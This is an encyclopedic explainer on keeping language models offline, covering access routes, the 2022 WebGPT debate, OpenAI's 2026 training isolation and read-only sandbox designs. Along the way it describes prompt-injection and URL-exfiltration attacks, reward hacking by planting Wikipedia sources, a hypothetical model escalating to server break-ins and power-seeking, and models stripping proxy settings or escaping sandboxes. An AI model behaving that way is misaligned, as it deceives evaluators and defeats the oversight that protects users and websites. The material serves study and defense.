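# Keeping language models offline as a safety measure

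## What it means for a language model to be offline

A language model is offline if, in a given product or run, it can neither fetch anything from the internet nor send anything to it. The model itself is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one likely word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the public web, and then build it into chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools. Some of these products can search the web, open pages or send messages. Others cannot, in some cases because the developer deliberately left out the connection over concerns about what the model might put online or do there before anyone had tested it properly.

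A language model is offline if its output cannot set off a request to another website. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was offline in this sense when it launched in 2022, even though people reached it through a website. An offline model still has a good deal of information about the web from its training data, but only up to the point where those data end. VentureBeat gave an example from the early days of web-searching models. A writing tool from the search company You.com ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training dated from the summer of 2020, and it still named Donald Trump as president when Joe Biden already held the office.

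Even a connected model does not access the internet by itself. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the first add-ons linking ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". A model can write instructions for booking a flight, but a person or another program has to carry them out. In OpenAI's description of WebGPT, a research prototype from 2021, the model received a question and a written summary of what a browser was showing, and it replied with commands such as "Search ..." or "Find in page: ...". Ordinary software ran each command and returned the browser's new state to the model, which collected passages until it could compose an answer. Without that software, the model could still write a search command, but no search would run.

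Whether a language model is offline depends on the system it runs in. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. By these definitions, an internet connection is part of the system. The same model can be offline in one product while connected in another, so a claim that a model "has no internet access" is incomplete unless it names the product.

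### The routes between a model and the internet

Suppose a language model writes a glowing review of a blender for someone who has never used it. Keeping the model offline blocks only some of the ways the review could reach a shop's website.

Most products start with search and page reading. Software fetches the pages that the model requests and adds their text to its input. Permission to do this is called read access, and it is also live access if the requests reach real websites as they are at that moment. In the false review example, read access mostly brings information in. The model can look up the blender's wattage and real buyers' complaints, which makes the fake more convincing, but it cannot post the review. An offline setting removes this access. A developer can also narrow it by replacing the live sites with a stored copy of the web, made up of pages saved earlier. OpenAI's *Offline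 web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page for organizations with strict data rules, describes a setting in which ChatGPT searches the company's own index and saved pages and cannot retrieve a page that is missing from them.

Posting and form filling require write access, which is permission to change something online. With this access, the software around the model submits the form, sends the email or passes the text straight to the shop's review system, and the review appears without anyone having read it. People who worry about models flooding the web are usually thinking of write access. This worry had some basis early on. Before OpenAI launched plugins, testers working with the company found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails. An offline setting prevents this, and so does a read-only setting.

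A model can also reach the internet through code, which is easier to overlook than a browser. Many products let a model write a program and then run it. If the machine that runs it has a network connection, a short script can submit the review as well as a browser could. Removing the model's browser doesn't prevent this, so the developer also has to cut the machine's connection or limit it to an allowlist, a list of the only addresses that the model or its code may contact. OpenAI blocked the connection completely for its first code tool in 2023. It conceded that this limited what the tool could do, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

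A user can also read the review on the screen, copy it and paste it into the shop's form, and no setting on the model's connection affects that. In a complaint against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a service with 43 uses, including "Testimonial & Review", whose output the user could "manually select, copy, paste, and use". According to the case summary in the FTC's *In the Matter of RYTR LLC*, the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed in, and some subscribers produced hundreds of reviews and a few produced tens of thousands. Nothing in this account depends on the model having a connection. Bloomberg Law (2025), in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, reported in December 2025 that the agency had withdrawn its settlement with Rytr. In the FTC's *Order Reopening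 and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners objected, among other things, that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews. The case is good evidence of how easily a user can produce false reviews, but it doesn't show how many users post them.

The remaining route is an API (application programming interface), through which outside programs send prompts to a model and receive its text. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT and was also available through an API, so that other companies could build it into their own software without obtaining the model itself. Someone who writes a review-posting program can request the blender review through the API and post it over their own connection. The model receives a prompt and returns text, just as it does in a chat, so it can be offline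 in the strict sense and still write the text for an automated posting operation. A restriction on a chat product also does not automatically extend to the API. OpenAI notes on its help page that offline web search applies to ChatGPT and does not describe how its API behaves.

Some developers go further and release models with open weights, which means anyone can download a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without the developer's involvement. Whoever downloads the model can connect it to a browser or a posting tool, and the developer cannot cut off that access.

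The settings differ mainly in the upper rows of this table:

| Route for the false review | Offline model | Stored copy in place of live search | Live access, reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and page reading | Closed | Saved pages only | Open |
| Posting and form filling | Closed | Depends on other settings | Closed |
| Code with a network connection | Closed | Depends on other settings | Depends on other settings |
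| User copies the answer | Open | Open | Open |
| Outside program calls the API | Open | Open | Open |

Misunderstandings tend to arise because a search setting controls only search, while a model's other connections depend on other settings. In ChatGPT, for instance, a workspace administrator controls connections to other apps separately, so an organization could limit search to saved pages and still leave a model able to act through a connected service.

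Products increasingly open several routes at once. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results before choosing again. The Singapore glossary adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight, and gives taking actions on the web as one example. An agent asked to promote the blender could research it, then write and post the review in the same run.

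Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. VentureBeat described an early system from the AI company DeepMind that took the first 20 pages of a Google search, condensed them into short paragraphs and kept the 50 most promising. It then wrote four candidate answers from each paragraph and picked the best of the 200. The documents do not have to come from the internet. One of OpenAI's 2023 plugins retrieved passages from an organization's files and emails, and OpenAI judged that the plugin had no external effects, which left privacy as the main risk.

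Anything a model reads can also influence its behavior. Prompt injection is text in a page or file that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a manufacturer might add a line to its site telling any AI that reads it to recommend the company's blender. Limiting a model to saved pages does not remove the problem because, as OpenAI warns on its help page, those pages may still contain malicious instructions.

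### Two kinds of harm, and two moments to restrict access

Complaints about machine-written text online conflate harmful content with low-quality content. Harmful content does damage through its meaning, and a single copy can be enough. Ji and colleagues sort the outputs that developers try to control into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and text that serves someone's malicious purpose, such as a scam. Low-quality generated content, often called slop, is machine-written text that someone publishes with little checking and that wastes readers' or moderators' time. Any one piece may be harmless, but large quantities cause problems.

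The blender review could do harm through its content or by adding to the volume of generated reviews. A false assurance that the motor can safely run for an hour could injure someone even if only one person reads it. Ten thousand bland reviews would injure nobody, but shoppers could no longer find the ones real owners wrote. The FTC's original complaint against Rytr had a count for each kind of harm. The agency alleged that the company gave subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and separately that Rytr acted unfairly by offering a tool that could produce numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. The FTC rejected both counts when it set the case aside, the second partly because the complaint had not shown that substantial injury to consumers was likely.

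Harmful content and slop have different remedies. To prevent harmful content, developers rely heavily on training the model to refuse harmful requests, and they measure the result by its refusal rate, the share of those requests it refuses. This training does little to reduce slop, because a model has no reason to refuse an ordinary request for a product description or a blog post. Cutting the model's connection, by contrast, stops all posts on the routes it closes, whether they are useful or worthless.

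A developer can restrict a model's internet access during training or when people use the finished product. Much of training needs no live connection because the developer uses text collected and stored beforehand. The model does need web access to learn by trial and error on tasks that involve searching or browsing, since it has to issue requests and see what comes back. OpenAI trained WebGPT this way, first on recordings of people using the browser and then on feedback about its answers, and noted that web access during training carried its own risks. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment.

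An offline rule, if it holds, closes far more of a model's routes to the outside world during training than after release. When the public uses a model, the rule leaves open the two routes at the bottom of the table, because users can copy its output and outside programs can call it. During training there are normally no such users or programs, so the model's own tools and code are almost the only way out. The rule also serves a different purpose in training, which is to keep a model whose behavior nobody has yet checked from acting on real websites.

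### From WebGPT to offline training

OpenAI presented WebGPT in December 2021. DeepMind followed in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that could look things up online, but withheld it from release for safety reasons. Unlike both systems, ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI opened it to anyone with an account on November 30, 2022. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, mentions that ChatGPT turned away questions about current topics and cited its lack of an internet connection. OpenAI (2022) gave no reason in its launch post for leaving out web access, so it is unclear whether this was a safety decision. The post listed other limitations, including plausible but false answers and occasional compliance with harmful instructions.

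On March 23, 2023, within four months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced plugins that connected it to the internet, at first for a small group of users. The plugins included a browser that could read pages but not submit forms, and services from companies such as Expedia and Instacart. Over the next two years, web access became an ordinary feature. In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October. ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for a user, followed in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the agent's announcement, subtitled "Bridging Research and Action", among its references.

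Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* on October 23, 2026 that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models, called frontier models, access the internet during training. The decision applied to training, so ChatGPT continued to search the web for its users.

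## The dispute over whether models should be kept offline

In October 2026, OpenAI decided to end live web access during frontier training, reversing its earliest practice. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI research prototype, accessed real websites during both training and use, and it soon became a test case for whether developers should connect language models to the internet at all. Jacob Hilton, who helped build WebGPT, defended the work in 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, criticized it the same year, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, replied to Habryka.

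All three were mainly concerned with what a model might do on its own. Other writers focus on what people do with a model's text, and would put most of the defenses at the point where someone publishes or receives that text.

### The Wikipedia example

*WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, lists all the commands that the model's browser accepted. These commands let the model search, follow links, and read and quote pages, but not fill in forms. The software ignored anything else the model wrote while browsing.

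The researchers nevertheless wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia "to construct a reliable-looking reference". For example, if someone asked one of their sample questions, how to train crows to bring gifts, the model could add a made-up method to the Wikipedia article on crows and then cite the article.

A model could learn to plant evidence without anyone intending it. OpenAI had collected about 21,500 human comparisons between two answers to the same question, and it used most of them to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the browsing model answers questions, the reward model scores the results, and the browsing model is adjusted to make whatever earned a high score more likely. The people comparing answers judged accuracy by the references, because researching each claim independently would have been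 difficult and subjective. A high score therefore depended on references that looked convincing, and a sentence the model had planted on Wikipedia could look as convincing as a genuine one. Even if the people who demonstrated the browser never did this, the researchers thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior once the model stumbled on it.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" only conjectured that a model might edit Wikipedia to create a source it could cite, but it gave evidence of a milder problem, the selection of convenient sources. The training procedure encouraged the model to pick references that the judges would find convincing, whether or not these gave a fair picture. The paper describes the model's habit of accepting whatever a question assumed as an early sign of this.

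Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because the model had no editing command and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to gain one. They allowed that a sufficiently capable system might acquire permissions its designers had not granted, citing Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society*. They cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the more serious risks that much more capable models might pose.

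They concluded from this that the more capable models become, the stronger the proof of safety developers should require before giving them web access, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which are planted opportunities to misbehave that alert the developer when a model takes one. This rule does not specify how much proof is enough or who decides, which matters because the developer who wants the access is normally also the one assessing the proof.

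Hilton later extended the example in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, a piece by the science writer Chris Patrick and a collaborator. He imagined a far more capable successor, "GPT-10", that OpenAI had accidentally trained to trick people. It edits Wikipedia to support a wrong answer. When its developers stop that, it breaks into Wikipedia's servers to change the pages. Eventually it seeks power over the people who score it, a step Hilton called contrived. The story is useful because it shows that each new barrier leaves the original incentive in place. As long as training rewards a convincing source more reliably than a true one, blocking one method makes the next more valuable to the model.

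### Habryka's objections to training on the live web

Habryka objected to where the research was heading, though he did not think GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. He saw WebGPT as reinforcement learning on the internet with very few safeguards, which he considered about the worst direction the field could take in terms of immediate risk.

One of his reasons was that actions on the internet have permanent side effects. A model that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and a developer can erase them by resetting a simulation but not on the internet. Attempts can also add up quickly. WebGPT's best version, for example, answered each question 64 times, and the software kept only the answer that the reward model ranked highest. If the model had been able to post, anything it put online during the 63 discarded attempts would have stayed there.

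Habryka also worried about agency, a model's capacity to pursue a goal through a long series of its own actions. Training on the web rewards planning, because a model that plans well gets better results there. Supervisors cannot follow every step, and they judge the results they see. Habryka expected this combination to make models more strategic, harder to understand and more likely to behave well only while someone is judging them.

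Christiano replied that WebGPT's rewards came from people's judgments of its answers and browsing, not from obscure long-term effects on the internet. He was right about how the reward worked, since Nakano and colleagues scored each answer with the reward model when the session ended. They also left reinforcement learning out of the three models they mainly evaluated, because it added little once the software could choose among many answers. Habryka's description therefore fits some versions of WebGPT better than the best one. But the Wikipedia example shows that Christiano's reply is incomplete, because a score based only on the answer can still reward a change to the outside world if that change makes the answer look better.

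Habryka's remaining worry was the precedent. He guessed that the main effect of the research would be to lead other people to connect language models to browsers. He generally agreed that it was reasonable to look for risky behavior while models were still weak, but he wanted strong safeguards and a clear announcement that this kind of research should soon stop. He did not think OpenAI had provided either.

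Someone else in the discussion pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with search access about six months before WebGPT, so OpenAI was following at least as much as leading. Facebook's system was more limited, since it could write a search query and receive documents but could not follow links. Web access became an ordinary product feature over the next few years, as Habryka feared. That doesn't show that WebGPT caused it, since a company selling a chatbot has an obvious reason to want current information in its answers.

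### Hilton's argument about cost

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, had already answered an earlier version of these objections. His post proposes building language models that rarely state falsehoods they could have recognized as such. He saw this as practice for the harder task of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Among the objections he considered was that work in the style of WebGPT might lead to AI being "let out of the box". He took the concern seriously but judged the case for it weak. His main argument has five steps when written out in full:

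1. As models become more capable, they need less access to the outside world to cause unintended harm.
2. A restriction therefore has to be severe to bring a meaningful safety benefit.
3. Severe restrictions impose large costs on research.
4. The benefit does not justify those costs.
5. So the fact that a research project connects a model to the web is a weak reason to avoid it.

The first step is plausible, because a model that cannot write a working program can do little with a network connection, while one that is very good at finding software flaws might do damage through a single unguarded route.

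The second step does not follow from it. Suppose a model of capability *c* needs at least an amount of access *a(c)* to do serious harm, and that *a(c)* falls as *c* rises. Capping access at *A* then prevents serious harm from every model for which *a(c)* is greater than *A*. As models improve, *a(c)* eventually drops below the cap and the protection ends. Stricter caps work for longer, but even a mild one protects while it lasts. Hilton's conclusion requires a further assumption, either that any practical restriction will soon stop working or that developers will not tighten the cap as models improve.

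Hilton acknowledged that there might be a period in which AI can do serious damage but cannot yet escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and that careless precedents could make this period more dangerous. He wrote that he did not find this argument persuasive, but did not say why, and he asked to hear a better version. Habryka replied that much of the field's planning assumed exactly such a period, because many proposals involve getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts and that cannot break out.

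Habryka's sharpest reply was to the fourth step. He argued that if even a little access allows a capable model to do great harm, access should be heavily restricted, and that inconvenience to researchers is no reason to skip a precaution that people need. This logic is correct. Whether a precaution is too burdensome depends on how much harm it prevents, and Hilton's passage contains no estimate of that harm. Habryka did not supply one either. To complete his argument, he would have to show that isolation prevents the harm, or at least delays it long enough for developers to find a better solution.

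He also doubted that the field would lose much by giving up this line of research, since in 2022 he knew of almost nobody else who trained models so directly on the web. That argument was reasonable at the time but is much weaker now, because a developer that gave up web access would be removing a standard feature of its products.

Habryka suggested that even modest limits on internet access could help by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. This benefit is different from blocking harmful actions, and I expect it to be smaller than he hoped.

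A language model learns from an enormous copy of the web during training, so cutting off its live access mostly withholds recent events and the reactions of real people, rather than general knowledge.

Hilton wanted researchers who gave models internet access to assess the risks conservatively before each project and to monitor what the models did. He thought connecting weak models early would reveal problems while the stakes were low and give organizations practice in handling them. He drew one "bright line" at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, and advised thinking carefully before crossing it. Products such as ChatGPT agent now do tasks of this kind for their users. A developer building such a product crosses Hilton's line if it trains the model on real websites rather than imitations.

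In the interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton said that most of WebGPT's benefit was practice. WebGPT's references let people check its answers, and a developer can correct a model only if someone can tell when it is wrong. This is a good argument for retrieval but a weaker argument for live access, because a model can also quote and cite pages from a stored copy of the web.

### Christiano's trade between intelligence and access

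WebGPT's acknowledgments thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, for suggesting the project. Christiano recalled telling the team that the case for risk seemed very weak. He also believed the team would probably have dropped the work if anyone had made a convincing argument against it.

Christiano thought the main danger lay in how intelligent models are. He was most worried about models that pursue results in ways people do not understand, or that appear cooperative during training while aiming at something else. A developer can get the same amount of useful work from a very capable model with little access or a less capable one with more, and Christiano preferred the second. For example, a modest model with web access can look up this month's research on a disease and summarize it, while an offline model cannot work out what the papers contain, however intelligent it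 is. He thought that denying a model web access added very little safety and made it significantly less useful, and that developers would compensate by building smarter models.

Christiano also worried that people who believe an offline model is safe because it is offline may build one that would be catastrophic if it ever got out. Safety would then depend on the model never leaking. He argued that a model capable enough to be dangerous online could probably cause serious trouble offline too, for instance by helping to develop the next model. He compared banning browsing to requiring plastic knives around an AI that would stab you if you turned your back, and advised against building such an AI.

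Habryka argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that a developer might prefer a system that is brilliant at one task but ignorant of much that it could use to gain influence. Isolation is one way to control what a model knows. He also thought that the leading laboratories were already counting on isolation, and cited a 2022 statement in which OpenAI expected AI systems to help with alignment research without needing unrestricted internet access. Another participant strongly disagreed, saying that hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic seemed interested in extensive isolation. They took the statement to mean that systems would stay offline during training, to help them turn out well, and might go online afterwards. Habryka accepted that much of his complaint about WebGPT concerned training.

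Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much of the risk from OpenAI's activities came from WebGPT. Christiano said his view would be very different if the share were more than 0.1 percent. Habryka thought 1 percent was a more reasonable starting point, since he estimated that the project occupied 4 or 5 percent of the company's research staff. Christiano replied that the direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. He would move toward Habryka's way of counting only if they included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money. Their figures were guesses, and they differed largely because the two men were counting different things.

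The weak point in Christiano's position is that developers can connect their models to the internet and also make them more intelligent. The trade he describes makes the world safer only if developers who connect their models also limit how intelligent those models are. Since 2022, they have built far more capable models and connected those too. His warning about leaks has held up better, because it applies to any developer that relies on isolation instead of making its model behave well.

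### Defenses where text is published or received

Keeping a model offline does little to stop a person who asks it for text and then misuses that text. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defenses against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal information or gain access to a computer.

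A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and ask them to open a link. Countless honest emails use the same wording. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including legitimate ones such as marketing. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on "the downstream sites where attackers use the outputs of AI models". For phishing, these are inboxes and browsers, where email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses have had a couple of decades to improve. A scanner works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

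They make a similar point about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarize a true news story accurately, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information.

They were criticizing the effort to train models to refuse and did not discuss internet connections, but the phishing example also applies to an offline rule. Refusal fails because the model cannot see what the email is for, while cutting the connection fails because the attacker sends the email from their own account. Likewise, a shop that accepts reviews only from customers who bought the blender will block most fake reviews, whether a person or a model wrote them, but keeping the model offline will block none that a user copies and pastes.

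The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means. The Wikipedia edit would be reward hacking. Wikipedia's volunteers could reverse the edit if they noticed it, but by then the model might already have received its reward. A developer can therefore agree with the essay about phishing and still keep a model offline during training.

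They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model has no way to check whether the subject consented. They still considered a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile, because users lose little by it compared with a refusal to write any email. The same comparison applies to internet access, which makes more sense to remove from a model that rewrites paragraphs than from one that people use to follow the news.

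Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles make it sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that testing and aligning models was not useless. A reader of their essay attributed the focus on models to companies advertising their systems as approaching human ability, which leads people to expect the systems to understand what a request is for, as a human assistant might.

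Later writers have made the distinction more precise. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system where people use it, and "upstream" for concerns about the model in general, such as its ability to evade human control. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) distinguishes the model, the product built on it, and the wider system, which includes monitoring. An offline rule involves both of McDermid and colleagues' categories, because it is a feature of the system but developers often adopt it out of concern about the model.

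The most serious objection to relying on downstream defenses is that the burden falls on people other than the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, realistic pictures no longer prove that something happened, so everyone has to find other ways of checking. When a customer generates a thousand low-quality articles, the developer earns money and unpaid moderators have to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but see no legal way to make them do so. One measure they favor is requiring companies that host models to monitor for misuse and report it. An investigator who can see hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence to work with than a model responding to a single request.

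### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger isolation for research jobs that run model-written code and more controls separating higher-risk jobs from the internet, designed so that no single breach would provide a way out. In October it ended live internet access during frontier training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the models now work with a stored version of the web.

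This is close to what the WebGPT researchers had recommended. OpenAI let a weak model browse live sites in training and withdrew that access once its models were far stronger. Using a stored copy of the web also addresses Habryka's complaint about permanent side effects, because actions inside the copy don't change the real web as long as the isolation holds. OpenAI's products still have web access, so the result resembles an arrangement raised in the 2022 discussion, in which models are offline during training and connected when people use them.

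The change fits parts of Hilton's argument too. He said that severe restriction would be expensive, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said it "incurred great cost" in making the August changes, which included better monitoring as well as isolation. OpenAI evidently decided that the changes were worth making for its most advanced training runs. But Campbell reported that it acted after a series of incidents, so its decision is better evidence of how it now sees the risk than of how well isolation works. Christiano's concern about leaks applies more strongly now than in 2022 because the isolated models are much more capable. Building the barrier so that a single breach isn't enough to get through it is a sensible response, but it doesn't show what a model would do after a second breach.

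### The factual questions behind the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much people should pay to avoid a small chance of a disaster. The rest depends on questions of fact:

1. Who puts generated text online? If people paste or send nearly all of it, as in the phishing example, taking away the model's connection will do little about spam and slop. It will do more if agents post a large share themselves.
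2. How much does web access improve a model's answers? Christiano's trade requires a large improvement, and one that a stored copy of the web cannot mostly supply.
3. Can a developer get most of the safety benefit by blocking write access alone? Hilton's bright line suggests that side effects are the place to be most careful. Habryka's worry about what models learn from the web would remain even if they could only read it.
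4. What is left of a restriction once outsiders can call the model through an API or download its weights?
5. How capable does a model have to be before a restriction stops holding it, and how long before that point could it do serious damage? If the period in between is long, isolation gives developers time to find something better. If it is very short, Hilton and Christiano were right to expect little from it.
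6. What do developers lose by restricting access? Hilton called the costs large without estimating them, and Habryka thought that in 2022 they were small.
7. Do small failures make developers more careful? Christiano expected that catching a successor to WebGPT gaming its rewards would teach the field a good deal at almost no direct cost. Habryka feared that the research would mainly encourage imitators.
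8. How good are the defenses at the receiving end? Email filters have had decades of investment, but a small forum may have only a few volunteers and a delete button.

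## How a model can be allowed to read the web but not write to it

A developer can also choose a middle option between keeping a model offline and letting it act freely on the web, which is to let it read but not write. Chatbot users benefit from a connection mostly through reading, because answering a question about this week's prices or a new law takes little more than current pages. Most of the harm to people outside the conversation, such as spam, fake reviews and planted Wikipedia edits, requires write access. A developer who allows only reading hopes to keep the benefit and avoid the harm, although users then have to book flights and send emails themselves.

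ChatGPT's first browser, a plugin OpenAI introduced in March 2023, was a text browser that could only request pages. OpenAI argued that reading from the internet "strictly expands" what a model can discuss, while form submission and other transactions create more openings for security and safety problems. It wrote that limiting the browser this way "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain kinds of risk. The browser ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and searched through Microsoft's Bing, so OpenAI could rely on Microsoft's work on filtering out unreliable or objectionable pages.

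Reading can burden websites even if it changes nothing on them. OpenAI limited how quickly the browser could send requests, and the browser followed sites' robots.txt files, which list the pages automated visitors should not access.

### Requests that can only read

Browsers communicate with websites through HTTP, a protocol in which every request has a method. GET asks for the page at an address. POST sends data for the site to process, such as the text someone typed into a form. When an agent opens a shop's page for a blender, its software sends a GET request and receives the page, including buyers' reviews. To publish a review, the agent would normally have to send a POST request containing the star rating and text. If its software sends only GET requests, it won't send that POST request, whatever the model writes.

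The 2023 browser worked this way, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now offers a similar limit. *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on its servers, describes a setting that allows GET and two other methods used only to request information. It blocks POST and the methods that replace, edit or delete things. In the guide's example of an attack, hidden instructions in a bug report make Codex send an attacker's server a programmer's note about their latest change. The setting would block this request because it uses POST.

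A read-only request still sends an address, which can contain information. By convention, GET requests only read, but a site's programmers can break that convention. Some newsletters, for example, unsubscribe anyone who opens a particular link.

The limit also applies only to the tool that has it. At its launch, ChatGPT agent had a terminal for running code and a visual browser in which it could click and type. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal could use GET only to download images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government statistics. The agent could not have posted a blender review from the terminal, but it could have filled in the shop's form in the browser. For the browser, OpenAI relied on other safeguards, mainly having the agent ask the user first.

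### Search indexes and stored pages

A model can read web pages without contacting the sites they came from. The operator's software visits pages in advance and stores their text in an index. When the model searches, the software returns matching results from the index, so the sites receive no request.

A model that searches the web through an index may still open live pages. The 2023 plugin used Bing's index to find pages and then opened the live versions. To prevent this, the operator has to supply the pages from a stored copy or give the model only what the index contains.

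OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that when Codex runs on a programmer's own computer, its web search by default uses an index maintained by OpenAI and does not fetch live pages. A user can switch to live search or turn search off. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, live search becomes the default.

OpenAI uses the index to reduce exposure to prompt injection. An attacker's edit to a page cannot affect the model until OpenAI indexes the new version. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

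A model that reads a stored copy of a web page cannot publish anything through it. A saved product page may still show a review form, but the form is not connected to the shop. As in ChatGPT, though, the Codex setting covers only search, so a user could limit search to indexed pages and still let a script contact the shop.

### Allowlists enforced outside the model's environment

Coding agents need more than search, because they install software packages and run programs that contact other machines. Developers often handle this with an allowlist and a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's environment and the internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that uses both. Anthropic describes how it works:

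1. The operating system gives commands inside the sandbox no direct route to the network.
2. A command that needs a website has to go through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the site's name with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code in its ordinary mode asks the user, who can allow the site for the session or for good. A stricter setting refuses without asking.

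The proxy sits outside the sandbox so that the model cannot change the rules. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on coding agents, warns that a model in training can see and remove proxy settings inside its own environment. The report's sandboxes therefore block direct traffic at the network level.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, draw the same principle from operating systems. An operating system checks each request a user's program makes, instead of relying on the program to stay out of other people's files. Pirch and colleagues would treat a language model as the untrusted user. They point out that written security guidance is not enforcement, because text the model reads later can override it. Enforcement in the network also needs testing. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training, reports that six sandboxes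 labelled as cut off could still reach the internet.

The two companies' defaults differ. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, setup scripts have full internet access to install what the project needs, and the agent then starts work offline. The user can allow it to reach a chosen list of domains, OpenAI's preset list of common software sources, or the whole internet. On a programmer's own computer, the commands Codex runs also start without network access. If the user turns it on, those commands have unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the proxy. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that combines file and network rules in one profile and lets a rule denying a domain override any rule allowing it.

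Claude Code's sandbox is off by default on a user's own machine, where the agent relies more on asking permission before running commands. In cloud sessions, Anthropic by default limits network access to package sources and other approved domains.

An allowlist is a crude way to separate reading from writing because it controls where traffic goes but has little control over what the traffic does. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents, acknowledges that allowing a domain opens the whole service. SplitBench's proxy can check a connection's destination but not its contents. Claude Code's proxy has the same limit in its normal configuration, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub can let stolen data out.

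OpenAI's preset list of allowed sites for Codex includes GitHub, GitLab and the main Python package index. A coding agent needs these sites to download software, but people also publish code, comments and documentation there. If the user allows all HTTP methods, the list permits posting a comment as well as downloading a library. Limiting Codex to read-only methods prevents most of this posting.

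Withholding passwords and access keys prevents more writing, since sites that accept posts generally require users to log in. Codex's cloud version removes the user's stored secrets before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes giving Claude Code limited write access to a code repository, with a proxy checking that its changes go only to the branch, or line of work, that the user chose.

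Traffic can also bypass the proxy. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so that tool may still reach a site missing from the sandbox's list. Some AI companies also run web search on their own servers as part of the API, and those searches would never pass through SplitBench's proxy. By default, SplitBench therefore forwards only requests for the model's text and refuses requests for the company's search or code tools.

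### Checks on the addresses a model opens

A read-only request can carry information in its URL, so OpenAI also checks URLs. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that opening a link sends the site its full URL, which sites commonly log. If a malicious page gets an agent to add the user's email address to the end of a link, the owner of the linked site can read it in the log, even though the agent only requested a page.

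OpenAI's software compares the address with an index of the public web that OpenAI built without reference to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain anything from this conversation, and the software opens it automatically. Otherwise, the software warns the user first. This is more precise than approving whole sites, because an address on a familiar site can still have private information added to it.

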